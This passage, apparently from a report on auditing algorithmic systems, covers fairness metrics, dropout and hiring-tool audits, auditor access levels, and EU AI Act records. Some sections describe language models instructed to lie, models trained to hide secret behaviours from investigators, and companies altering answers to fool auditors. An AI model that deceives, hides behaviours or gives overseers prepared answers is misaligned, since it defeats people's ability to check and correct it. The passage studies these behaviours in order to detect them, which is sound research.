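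Verifying a fairness claim, such as Moodle's claim of equal performance, requires results for each group. Fernsel and colleagues were concerned about Moodle's claim because earlier studies had repeatedly found that dropout predictors work better for majority groups, which have more examples in the training data. Even with complete records, an auditor also needs to know which results should be equal.

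### Comparing results for two groups

Four common measures compare how a system treats two groups. A "true case" here is someone who really has, or will have, the outcome the system predicts.

- The **demographic parity gap** is the difference between the shares of the two groups that the system flags.
- The **selection-rate ratio** is the lower of those two shares divided by the higher.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of people who are not true cases but whom the system flags anyway. The auditor calculates it for each group and compares the results.
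- **Precision** is the share of flagged people who are true cases, again calculated for each group.

The parity gap and the selection-rate ratio require only the system's decisions and each person's group. False positive rates and precision also require information about what happened to people afterwards, which an employer can't know for the applicants it rejected.

Suppose a college uses software to flag students who are likely to fail a course. In this example, 50 of 100 part-time students and 20 of 100 full-time students would fail. In both groups, the software finds 80 percent of the students who would fail, and 80 percent of its flags are correct.

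| | Part-time students | Full-time students |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Recall (share of failing students found) | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

The college could truthfully say that its software works equally well for both groups, since recall and precision are the same. A part-time student who was going to pass could reply that, among such students, the software flagged part-time students at four times the rate of full-time students. Overall, the software flags 50 percent of part-time students and 20 percent of full-time students, so the parity gap is 30 percentage points and the selection-rate ratio is 0.4.

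Even the ratio depends on which students the auditor counts. If they are the ones the software leaves alone, the shares are 50 and 80 percent, and the ratio rises to 0.625, although the gap is still 30 points.

### Why a system can't satisfy every measure

The false positive rates differ because the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of true cases. Let p be a group's base rate, R its recall and P its precision. Correct flags make up Rp of the group. There are (1 − P)/P false alarms for each correct flag, and only a share 1 − p of the group can receive one. So

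false positive rate = R × (1 − P)/P × p/(1 − p)

The false positive rate is 0.8 × 0.25 × 1, or 20 percent, for part-time students and 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 5 percent, for full-time students. If a system has the same nonzero recall and the same precision in both groups, its false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or it never raises a false alarm.

The college could equalise the false positive rates by flagging another 12 full-time students who were going to pass. Both rates would then be 20 percent, and recall would still be 80 percent in both groups. But precision for full-time students would fall to 50 percent, and no part-time student would be better off. If the college instead lowered the rate for part-time students to 5 percent and kept precision at 80 percent, the software would find only 20 percent of the part-time students who were going to fail.

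Chouldechova published this result in 2017. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with a simulated population of 20,000 people in two groups, with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. The group with the higher base rate had a higher false positive rate and a lower rate of missed cases at every common threshold the simulation used for flagging people.

Smola and Smola prove a more general version for risk scores. They consider three kinds of fairness:

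- Both groups have the same distribution of scores.
- People with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.
- A given score means the same risk in both groups.

When base rates differ between groups, a useful score can satisfy two of these criteria only if it predicts perfectly. For example, if a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, and both groups have the same distribution of scores, then their average risk must also be the same, so their base rates can't differ.

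The dispute over COMPAS was an example of this. ProPublica objected to unequal error rates. Northpointe, the developer, replied that among defendants with the same score, the same fraction reoffended in both groups. Both could be right about the figures. Researchers had encountered similar conflicts over educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

Fairness is still possible and worth measuring, because the result rules out only exact equality on several measures at once. A college can still keep each difference within a limit, or improve the software so that it makes fewer errors. Smola and Smola show that approximate fairness is compatible with useful predictions, although the trade-off gets worse as the difference in base rates grows. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) also shows that a risk score can mean the same thing in both groups while the yes-or-no decisions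 based on it have equal error rates, although the precision of those decisions would still differ.

Base rates also depend on how the records behind them were made. Mukundan and colleagues note that arrest records reflect where police look and what they write down, as well as who commits offences. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than others, part of the difference in base rates may come from policing, and no fairness measure calculated from the arrests can show how much.

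*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing which measure should matter most according to the use, since the mathematics does not determine this. Missed cases may be the main concern for a screening test that leads to a second look. For a decision to detain someone, false positives matter most, because each is a person held who would not have offended. Equal recall seems the better aim if the college offers flagged students free tutoring, while equal false positive rates seem better if it makes them repeat a term.

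Philosophers also disagree about whether equal false positive rates are a measure of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that they are not, noting that base rates in criminal justice differ far more between men and women than between races. A court that insisted on equal false positive rates for men and women would therefore have to apply different risk thresholds to them or accept worse predictions.

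Adding more measures doesn't remove the need to choose. Smola and Smola's title theorem states that no finite checklist can certify fairness. If the data for two groups differ at all, a system can pass every test on the list and still treat the groups differently by some other comparison. Many such differences may be harmless, so the theorem doesn't imply that every system is unfair. But an auditor should name the tests a system passed rather than certify it as fair.

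### False alarms in Wisconsin

The Markup's 2023 investigation found that Wisconsin's dropout predictor was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. It was wrong at significantly higher rates for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils. According to The Markup, the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair.

The three-quarters figure applies only to warnings. The introduction to The Markup's later article *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) applies it to the system's predictions in general, which is misleading because nearly all pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time.

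Perdomo and colleagues found a different problem with the same system. Its scores underestimated White pupils' chances of graduating by more than non-White pupils' chances. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80 percent, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils had scores closer to 0.6. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally at risk.

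Both findings can be true. Black and Hispanic pupils drop out more often, so more of them get a warning, including more of those who go on to graduate. But they may also wait longer for help than White pupils at the same risk. The waiting does more harm if a warning leads to tutoring, while the false alarms do more harm if a warning mainly lowers teachers' expectations. The superintendent of one school district told The Markup that the state "just handed us the data" and left schools to work out what to do with it.

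The legal case for using race has a similar gap. In García Mathewson's *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, explains that civil rights law usually requires a public body's use of race to be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". García Mathewson argues that preventing dropout, though it sounds like such an interest, can't justify a system that doesn't work. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union sees a potential violation if the labels stigmatise pupils without any demonstrable benefit to offset this. An auditor of this ethics claim would therefore need evidence about outcomes. The Markup goes too far when it says in its summary that the system had no effect on graduation for high-risk pupils, because Perdomo and colleagues estimated an improvement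 but could not rule out zero.

The state's spokesperson denied that the system was racist, calling it "math that reflects our systems" in an unequal society. In the year before the investigation, 94 percent of White pupils graduated on time, compared with 82 percent of Hispanic and 71 percent of Black pupils. This inequality explains why the scores differ between groups, but it doesn't justify failing to tell schools in the guide that the system uses race.

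Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black pupils at a high school near Milwaukee, gave their views in *We're Not Living a Predicted Life*. Townsend wanted the state to use its figures to improve schools in high-risk areas instead of labelling children. Newton thought it was wrong to try to predict anyone's future, and that schools should help pupils who need housing or other resources. They also wrote that their success proved the algorithm wrong, but most pupils with a high-risk label graduate anyway, so their success doesn't prove that. A more accurate algorithm still would not answer their main objection.

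Two leaders of one school's Black Student Union can't speak for every pupil in the state. An auditor would have to ask a wider sample, including pupils who received help because of a warning, to find out how common their view is. Others shared their objection, though, and the state removed the scores from school dashboards in October 2023 while it considered changes.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

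New York City has made measuring fairness a legal requirement for some hiring tools. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer using an automated tool to screen candidates or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool, including how to ask for a different selection process.

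For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports.

The audits measure a version of the selection-rate ratio, called an impact ratio in the law. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. As a rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8.

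The law covers race and sex but not age, disability or pregnancy. Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, so many audits gave no ratio for Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants. The law also doesn't require auditors to test whether a tool picks good candidates. Software that chose people at random would score very well, and an audit wouldn't detect software that rejected qualified women and unqualified men at the same rate.

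An impact ratio based on the median score can fail to reflect how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

A company can also publish an audit that includes little or no data about its own applicants, because auditors may pool records from several employers. When there are too few records, auditors may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used a random number function to generate applicants' scores, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

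In 83 percent of the audits, information about race or sex was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If s of a group's n known applicants advanced, and x applicants did not state their group, the group's real selection rate lies somewhere between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose another 20 applicants in the example with 100 men and 100 women had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate could be from 40/120 to 60/120. With the men's rate at 0.5, the impact ratio could be between 0.67 and 1. Across the audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70 percent of the ratios would have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely because it assigns every unknown applicant to one group. When the researchers assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others,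 the figure was 28 percent.

Some companies nevertheless drew sweeping conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor said tools had passed its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

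Enforcement has been weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of them never reached the department. The department had not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

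The department accepted most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. *Don’t Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 note by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department that now has a larger budget and staff, a new division for research and analytics, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. The note lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities, and the firm expects more investigations. Better enforcement could correct the miscalculated and missing audits, but a selection-rate ratio would still only compare how often different groups are selected.

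Still, the law made figures public, and outsiders used them to find out how limited the audits were. A general duty to be fair would probably not have achieved this.

### Privacy and the data that fairness tests need

Comparing a system's results by race requires data on people's race. Data protection law and common sense both discourage institutions from collecting this data without a good reason, and people may reasonably refuse to provide it, which leaves the fairness test incomplete. The right to withhold information can therefore conflict with the right to equal treatment, even if everyone acts in good faith.

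Removing race from a model's inputs doesn't resolve this. The model can still pick up differences between groups from other information, such as a pupil's school or address, and an auditor without data on race couldn't tell. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ between groups, removing all group information from the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything useful for prediction. The pupils in Wisconsin objected to a system that used race to predict their future, but an auditor can use race afterwards to count errors without giving it to the model or the teachers.

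The auditor may not need individual records either. For the college's software, the auditor only needs to know how many students in each group the software flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, missed and rightly left alone. A trusted third party could match the predictions with students' backgrounds and release only those four numbers for each group. The auditor would then have to trust the matching. Small groups would also remain a problem, because if a course has only one deaf student, the totals for deaf students reveal that student's result. Leaving out small groups protects their privacy, but then nobody checks how the system treats them.

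Synthetic data avoids the privacy problem, but it is weak evidence of a program's error rate for each group of real students, because the measured rate depends on how someone invented the records.

An institution can sometimes avoid the conflict by making decisions about groups instead of individuals. Venzke recommends using aggregate data wherever it is enough, since this can protect both privacy and civil rights. If Wisconsin directed money to schools with low graduation rates, it would not need to predict anything about individual pupils or use their race. The state would still have to check whether the help reached all groups within those schools.

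### Who chooses the norm

An auditor who can choose a fairness measure after seeing the results can usually choose the verdict. The college's software passes a test of equal precision but fails a test of equal false positive rates. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select data or models that produce more flattering figures. An honest auditor has a milder version of this problem, because choosing a measure means giving some people's complaints priority over others'.

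The best reply is that someone other than the auditor can set the norm and publish it before anyone sees the results. The college would name the groups to compare, the type of error that matters, the largest acceptable difference, how missing data will be treated, and what it will do if the software fails. If flagged students have to repeat a term, for instance, it could promise to stop using the software if the false positive rates for part-time and full-time students differ by more than five percentage points. With rates of 20 and 5 percent, the software would fail, and the college could not switch its standard to equal precision after seeing the results.

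New York's impact ratio divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. A published formula therefore needs a worked example or an equally exact description.

Publishing a norm in advance prevents the college from changing it later, but doesn't make it a good norm. The college could choose a test that it already expects to pass, as an employer might prefer a selection-rate ratio because it doesn't measure how many qualified people the software rejects. The argument for reasons is strongest here, because the college can't settle by calculation whether false alarms are worse than missed students. The college has to explain its choice, and students need a chance to object before the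 norm takes effect.

An auditor can check much of that without choosing the norm. Dated drafts, meeting minutes and replies to objections show who took part and whether anything changed as a result. If the college defends a higher false positive rate by citing the benefits of tutoring, the auditor can ask for evidence that tutoring works. The auditor can report that the software met the college's limit and that the part-time students had asked for a stricter one.

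## How much access does each kind of claim need?

To check whether a college's software stays within a limit on false positive rates, an auditor needs the software's flags and each student's group and result, but doesn't need to see how the software calculates a flag. If the college also claims that nobody can trick the software, for instance by putting a particular word in an essay, testing from outside would do little to verify that claim, because the auditor would have to guess the word.

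Researchers disagree about how often auditors need to see inside a system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees the outputs.
- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probability a language model gave each word.
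- With white-box access, the auditor sees the model's weights and all its internal calculations, and can train it further.
- With outside-the-box access, the auditor gets material about the system, such as source code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

An auditor can have information about a system without being able to run it. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents had transcripts and interviews but couldn't run the main model.

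### The dispute over black-box testing

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can reveal faults but can't rule them out, because no auditor can try every input. Their example is a language model that might adjust its answers to please liberal or conservative users. An auditor with black-box access can only try some conversations and look for differences, while one with white-box access can use a classifier to check whether the model's internal calculations contain any trace of the user's politics. Finding none is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers this way.

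White-box access also lets the auditor train the model on a few new examples, which can bring back harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove. Outside-the-box access can help explain a fault, for example by showing that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit and access to the whole training process often unnecessary. Developers can produce very different models from the same training data or the same procedure, so neither establishes how the finished model behaves. A black-box test examines the finished model directly. The auditor can also reuse the test on other models, try situations that haven't arisen yet, and avoid seeing most trade secrets.

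The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices, and that some audits need more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have deeper access when an audit calls for more scrutiny, and to disclose what access they had. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly treats black-box access as the minimum for the most advanced models and calls for internal access for some high-stakes questions.

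Error rates and selection rates describe a system's outputs, so black-box access can be enough to check them if the auditor also knows the correct answers or people's groups. A claim that a company chose its training data carefully is about the company's conduct, so checking it requires outside-the-box access. A claim about outcomes, such as reduced dropout, requires an estimate of what would have happened without the system, however much access to the model the auditor has.

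### A simulated auditor with three resources

Both papers rely mainly on argument and earlier research. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, measured the benefit of access in three tasks and compared access with two other things an auditor might ask for.

They varied three resources:

- Model access started with the model's answer. It then added the numerical score or probabilities behind the answer, and finally the hidden layers, which are intermediate stages of the model's calculation. The layer nearest the output came first.
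- Data was the number of queries whose answers the auditor could use.
- Computing power was the size of the auditor's own model, measured by its number of parameters.

The simulated auditor was a small neural network called a probe. Goyal and colleagues trained each probe on examples whose correct verdict they knew, then scored it on examples it had not seen. They ran every combination of resources 64 times, with different random starting values and data samples.

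| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Queries the auditor could use | 4–100 for each estimate | 1–1,400 for each classifier | 100–3,000 for each language model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Score | Average error of the estimate | AUC | AUC |

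The AUC here measures how well a probe separates swapped answers or lies from honest answers. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

### Estimating a fairness gap

In the fairness task, the probe estimated each classifier's demographic parity gap. The classifiers took five numbers as input, including one for the person's group, and learned from artificial data. To get a wide range of gaps, Goyal and colleagues penalised unequal treatment when training some classifiers and rewarded it when training others.

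Data and computing power mattered more than access. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

The result for data makes sense because a parity gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Suppose the college's software flags 50 percent of part-time and 20 percent of full-time students, and an auditor tests 50 students from each group. The standard error of the estimated gap is

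√(0.5 × 0.5/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.09

or 9 percentage points. With 5,000 students from each group, it falls to 0.9 points. The auditor needs no hidden layers for this.

The result for computing power is probably a poor guide to real audits, because subtracting one average from another takes very little computation. The probe had to learn how to estimate the gap. With 100 queries, it received 5,450 numbers at once, and the smallest probes had only one or two units in each layer, so larger ones did better, as expected.

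### Detecting swapped answers

In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input. For example, an auditor might ask about an applicant the model would reject and receive the response for a similar applicant it would accept. The task was to use the probe to detect these substitutions from the auditor's query and the reported response.

Access mattered most here. Probes that saw only the yes-or-no answer stayed at an AUC of about 0.50, whatever their size and however many queries they had. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, access to the score behind the answer raised the AUC by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The average with all this access was still only about 0.69, but it includes probes with a single query per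 model, which did little better than guessing. Going beyond about 100 queries added little.

The first hidden layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and retains information that later layers lose. How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs on which the model was roughly as confident as on the original. When they instead used the most similar input with the opposite answer, the model's score was often close to zero, and a probe with access to the score detected nearly every swap.

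The experiment didn't cover the case where a developer runs a separate, fairer model for auditors. The hidden layers would then match the auditor's input, and a probe for mismatches would detect none.

### Detecting lies by language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used conversations from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks a language model whether a statement is true, for example "Bishkek is the name of a city." The model also gets an instruction, hidden from the probe, to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise gets right.

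On average across the four models, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUC, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of conversations from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them. A probe with 25 times as many parameters gained at most 0.035.

The benefit of access varied between models. With only the text of the replies from 3,000 conversations, the AUC was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, so full access could add much more for Mistral. A law that set one level of access for all models would therefore require too much for some or too little for others.

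The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, the models lied by choosing a wrong letter in a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge. Llama's AUC was 0.57 when the probe had the reply and its probabilities, but 0.49 with every hidden layer. Training on more conversations also tended to make probes with hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies.

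Goyal and colleagues suggest the probes may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. If so, the high scores have a construct validity problem, and a company could not use them to support the claim that its model never lies to customers.

Access to a model's internals also helps little if the auditor can't interpret them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of investigations by chatting with the model, and in 58.0 percent with the best black-box tool, which used another model to write varied texts for the suspect model to continue. All the white-box tools did worse than this black-box tool, and one meant to make the model more honest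 reduced success to 22.3 percent.

The investigator sometimes didn't use its tools, or used them and still guessed wrong. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might do better. But the investigator also had a harder task than the probes of Goyal and colleagues, which had learned what to look for from labelled lies.

### Exchanging data for access

If a company refuses to show an auditor its model's internals, more data may sometimes make up for the missing access. Goyal and colleagues study this using level curves, which join combinations of resources that give the same audit quality. If one curve includes both a combination with much access and little data and another with little access and much data, the auditor can substitute one resource for the other.

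The lie-detection results for Mistral show such an exchange. They are average AUCs for the largest probe. Without access to the hidden layers, the probe still had the replies and a summary of their word probabilities.

| Model | 100 conversations, one hidden layer | 1,000 conversations, no hidden layers | 3,000 conversations, no hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
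| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.932 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.915 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.843 | 0.884 |

For Mistral, 900 more conversations roughly made up for not having access to one hidden layer. For Gemma, it took 2,900 more, and for Llama and Qwen, even 2,900 more were not enough. This substitution also depended on word probabilities, which are a form of grey-box access. With only the text of Mistral's replies, 3,000 conversations gave an AUC of 0.798, so strict black-box access would not have been enough.

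A better method could change how many conversations it takes to replace access to a hidden layer. Goyal and colleagues compressed each hidden layer to 256 numbers so that small probes could read it. They also tried logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, on the hidden layer nearest the output for 3,000 Mistral conversations. It scored 0.971 with the compressed layer and 0.994 with the full one. An auditor might therefore need far more than 900 conversations to replace access to the full layer.

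Auditors can sometimes work without access to the model. Under American employment law, people who allege that a hiring tool discriminates may have to prove that a less discriminatory one would have served the employer as well. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose training as few as seven small models and using them to estimate how fair and accurate a model as large as the employer's could be. The claimant doesn't need to see the employer's model, but the employer must still provide a sample of the training data and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. Cen and colleagues have tested the method only on synthetic data.

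### Answers prepared for the auditor

Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor and the public get answers from the same system. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators usually have to announce an audit, and the company may provide a special API for it. A company that recognises the auditor's queries can change the answers it gives to them and leave its product unchanged.

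*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. When Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams, Meta tracked their search terms, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. This made the library look cleaner and let Meta avoid the cost of systematically verifying advertisements.

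A company may need to change very few answers. If the true parity gap is d, the auditor allows a gap of ε and the smaller group has n people in the test, Godinot and colleagues show that the company must change at least

(d − ε) × n

answers. To hide one percentage point in a test of 400 people, half from each group, it needs to change two. If the college's auditor tested 100 students from each group and allowed a gap of 5 points, the college could hide its 30-point gap by changing 25 of the 200 answers.

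Asking more questions through the same API doesn't solve this. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with no other source can't distinguish well-prepared answers from those of a fair model. The auditor of an email agent had the same problem, because the log could look the same whether or not the agent had left out an email.

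The best protection against manipulated answers is evidence that the company doesn't control, such as the answers ordinary users receive. This evidence can be imperfect. In one test in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources*, the auditor inferred people's gender from their names, which worked 94.2 percent of the time. By checking 127 of 750 queries against that evidence, the auditor still had a 70 percent chance of detecting manipulation. The auditor must measure the error rate of such guesses independently, because a company that supplied the figure could pass off altered answers as wrong guesses.

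An auditor can also mix in a few cases for which it already knows the system's normal answer. If the company changes m of n answers and can't recognise the k known cases, the chance of catching it is about

1 − (1 − m/n)^k

With ten known cases, the auditor would have a 74 percent chance of catching the college's 25 changes, but only a 5 percent chance of catching two changes among 400 answers. The known cases must stay secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* proves that a company that knows the auditor's reference data can choose answers that match that data and look fair.

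Godinot and colleagues propose also hiding which answers the auditor checks. The company answers many more questions than the auditor will check and commits to its answers. The auditor then uses encryption to read a random sample without revealing which answers it contains. Since the company can't tell which answers will count, it has to change a larger share of them to be reasonably sure of passing. In simulations with credit, court and hate-speech data, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But detection remained unlikely for the hate-speech data, where the smallest group made up about 8 percent of cases.

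These defences assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that colludes with an auditor. Cryptographic proofs can confirm that an auditor calculated correctly, but not that the auditor used the model's real answers. If several auditors report over many rounds, the honest ones can compare each new report with earlier ones.

An auditor with white-box access also needs run records or a sample of customers' results to confirm that customers use the model being audited. Otherwise, a company could give the auditor access to a fair model that none of its customers use.

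### Limits of the experiments, and a better one

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their three tasks don't represent all audits. Two used tiny classifiers and synthetic data, and the third used benchmark conversations instead of a working product. The probes also learned from labelled examples, which real auditors seldom have because companies are unlikely to hand over labelled sets of their own swapped answers.

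The experiments didn't vary documentation or logs, though Goyal and colleagues say their framework could include them. This is a large gap, because documents and source code made three of the claims about Moodle's dropout predictor auditable.

The scores are best read as lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve, since a better method might do more with the same resources. A low score for black-box access doesn't prove that that access is inadequate. The contour plots are biased upward because they show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which may partly reflect luck.

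A more decisive experiment would use a realistic product built on an open model, such as an assistant that answers parents' questions about admissions. The researchers would plant faults in it and write true and false claims about its accuracy, fairness and data protection. They would randomly assign each audit team black-box access, either alone or with one of the following: hidden layers, documents and logs, or a sample of the answers real parents received. All teams would have the same budget, and AI investigators could repeat the audits many times.

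In half of the audits, another team would play a dishonest company and could alter answers or substitute a separate model. The researchers would count how often each group of auditors reached the right verdict, including "undecidable" where the evidence could not settle the claim. Some faults should be of kinds the auditors had never seen, since the lie detectors failed mostly on those. For an outcome claim, the researchers could choose a product that a randomised trial had already evaluated, withhold the result from the auditors, and see which records led them to the same answer.

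## What the law requires to be recorded, and what missing evidence means

Moodle's developers decided for themselves what to record about their dropout predictor, and so did the firm with the email agent. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union will soon have less freedom. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists the documents they must write and requires their systems to be able to log events.

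Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, that make a system high-risk. Annex I lists safety laws for products such as medical devices, and AI in those products can also be high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because the technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline of 2 August.

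If a company puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it makes no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

Annex III covers some uses in education, but a tool that only warns teachers about possible dropouts might fall outside it. We assume below that the invented school's predictor counts as high-risk.

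### The technical file

Under Article 11, the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must write technical documentation demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page gives the minimum contents, which include:

- the system's version, its intended purpose and what it optimises for
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
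- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the testing procedures and metrics, with test logs and dated reports signed by the people responsible
- the accuracy for particular groups of people, and potentially discriminatory effects
- a plan for monitoring the system's performance after sale.

Moodle's predictor lacked much of this, including reasons for its fixed training settings and results for different groups of students. A file that met Annex IV would include both.

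The file would not let an auditor repeat the tests, because the provider must describe the test data but does not have to include them. The provider also writes the file and often checks it. Depending on the system, a provider can show compliance through its own internal control or through an assessment by an outside body. The 2026 amendment lists the kinds of systems that outside bodies can apply to assess, and biometric systems are the only Annex III uses on the list. A vendor of hiring software will therefore normally assess its own system.

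The file required by Article 11 is meant for national authorities and outside assessment bodies. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain it through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. These provisions do not give a rejected job applicant the same access.

Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger ones the EU calls small mid-caps, may provide the same elements on a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up. The simplified form lowers the cost of compliance but may give an auditor less detail about each design choice.

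### Logs without a fixed list of events

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer, the organisation that uses it, monitor its operation.

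The article prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

The minimum log need not cover people without a match, so an auditor can't use it to calculate how often the system mistakes an innocent passer-by for someone on the watchlist. Suppose the cameras report 20 matches in a day and the police find that 15 were wrong. The auditor can calculate from the log that 75 percent of the matches were false. But if 10,000 people walked past, the system wrongly matched about 0.15 percent of them, and if 100,000 did, about 0.015 percent. A count of the faces checked would let the auditor calculate this rate without any faces being stored.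 The auditor would still not know how many people on the watchlist the system had missed.

For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events to log. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. A hiring tool's log might include each score but not whether a recruiter looked at it.

The Act also lets companies delete logs much sooner than documents. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, but they must keep the logs under their control for a minimum of only six months, according to its *Article 19*. Deployers must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, also with a minimum of six months, unless other law says otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

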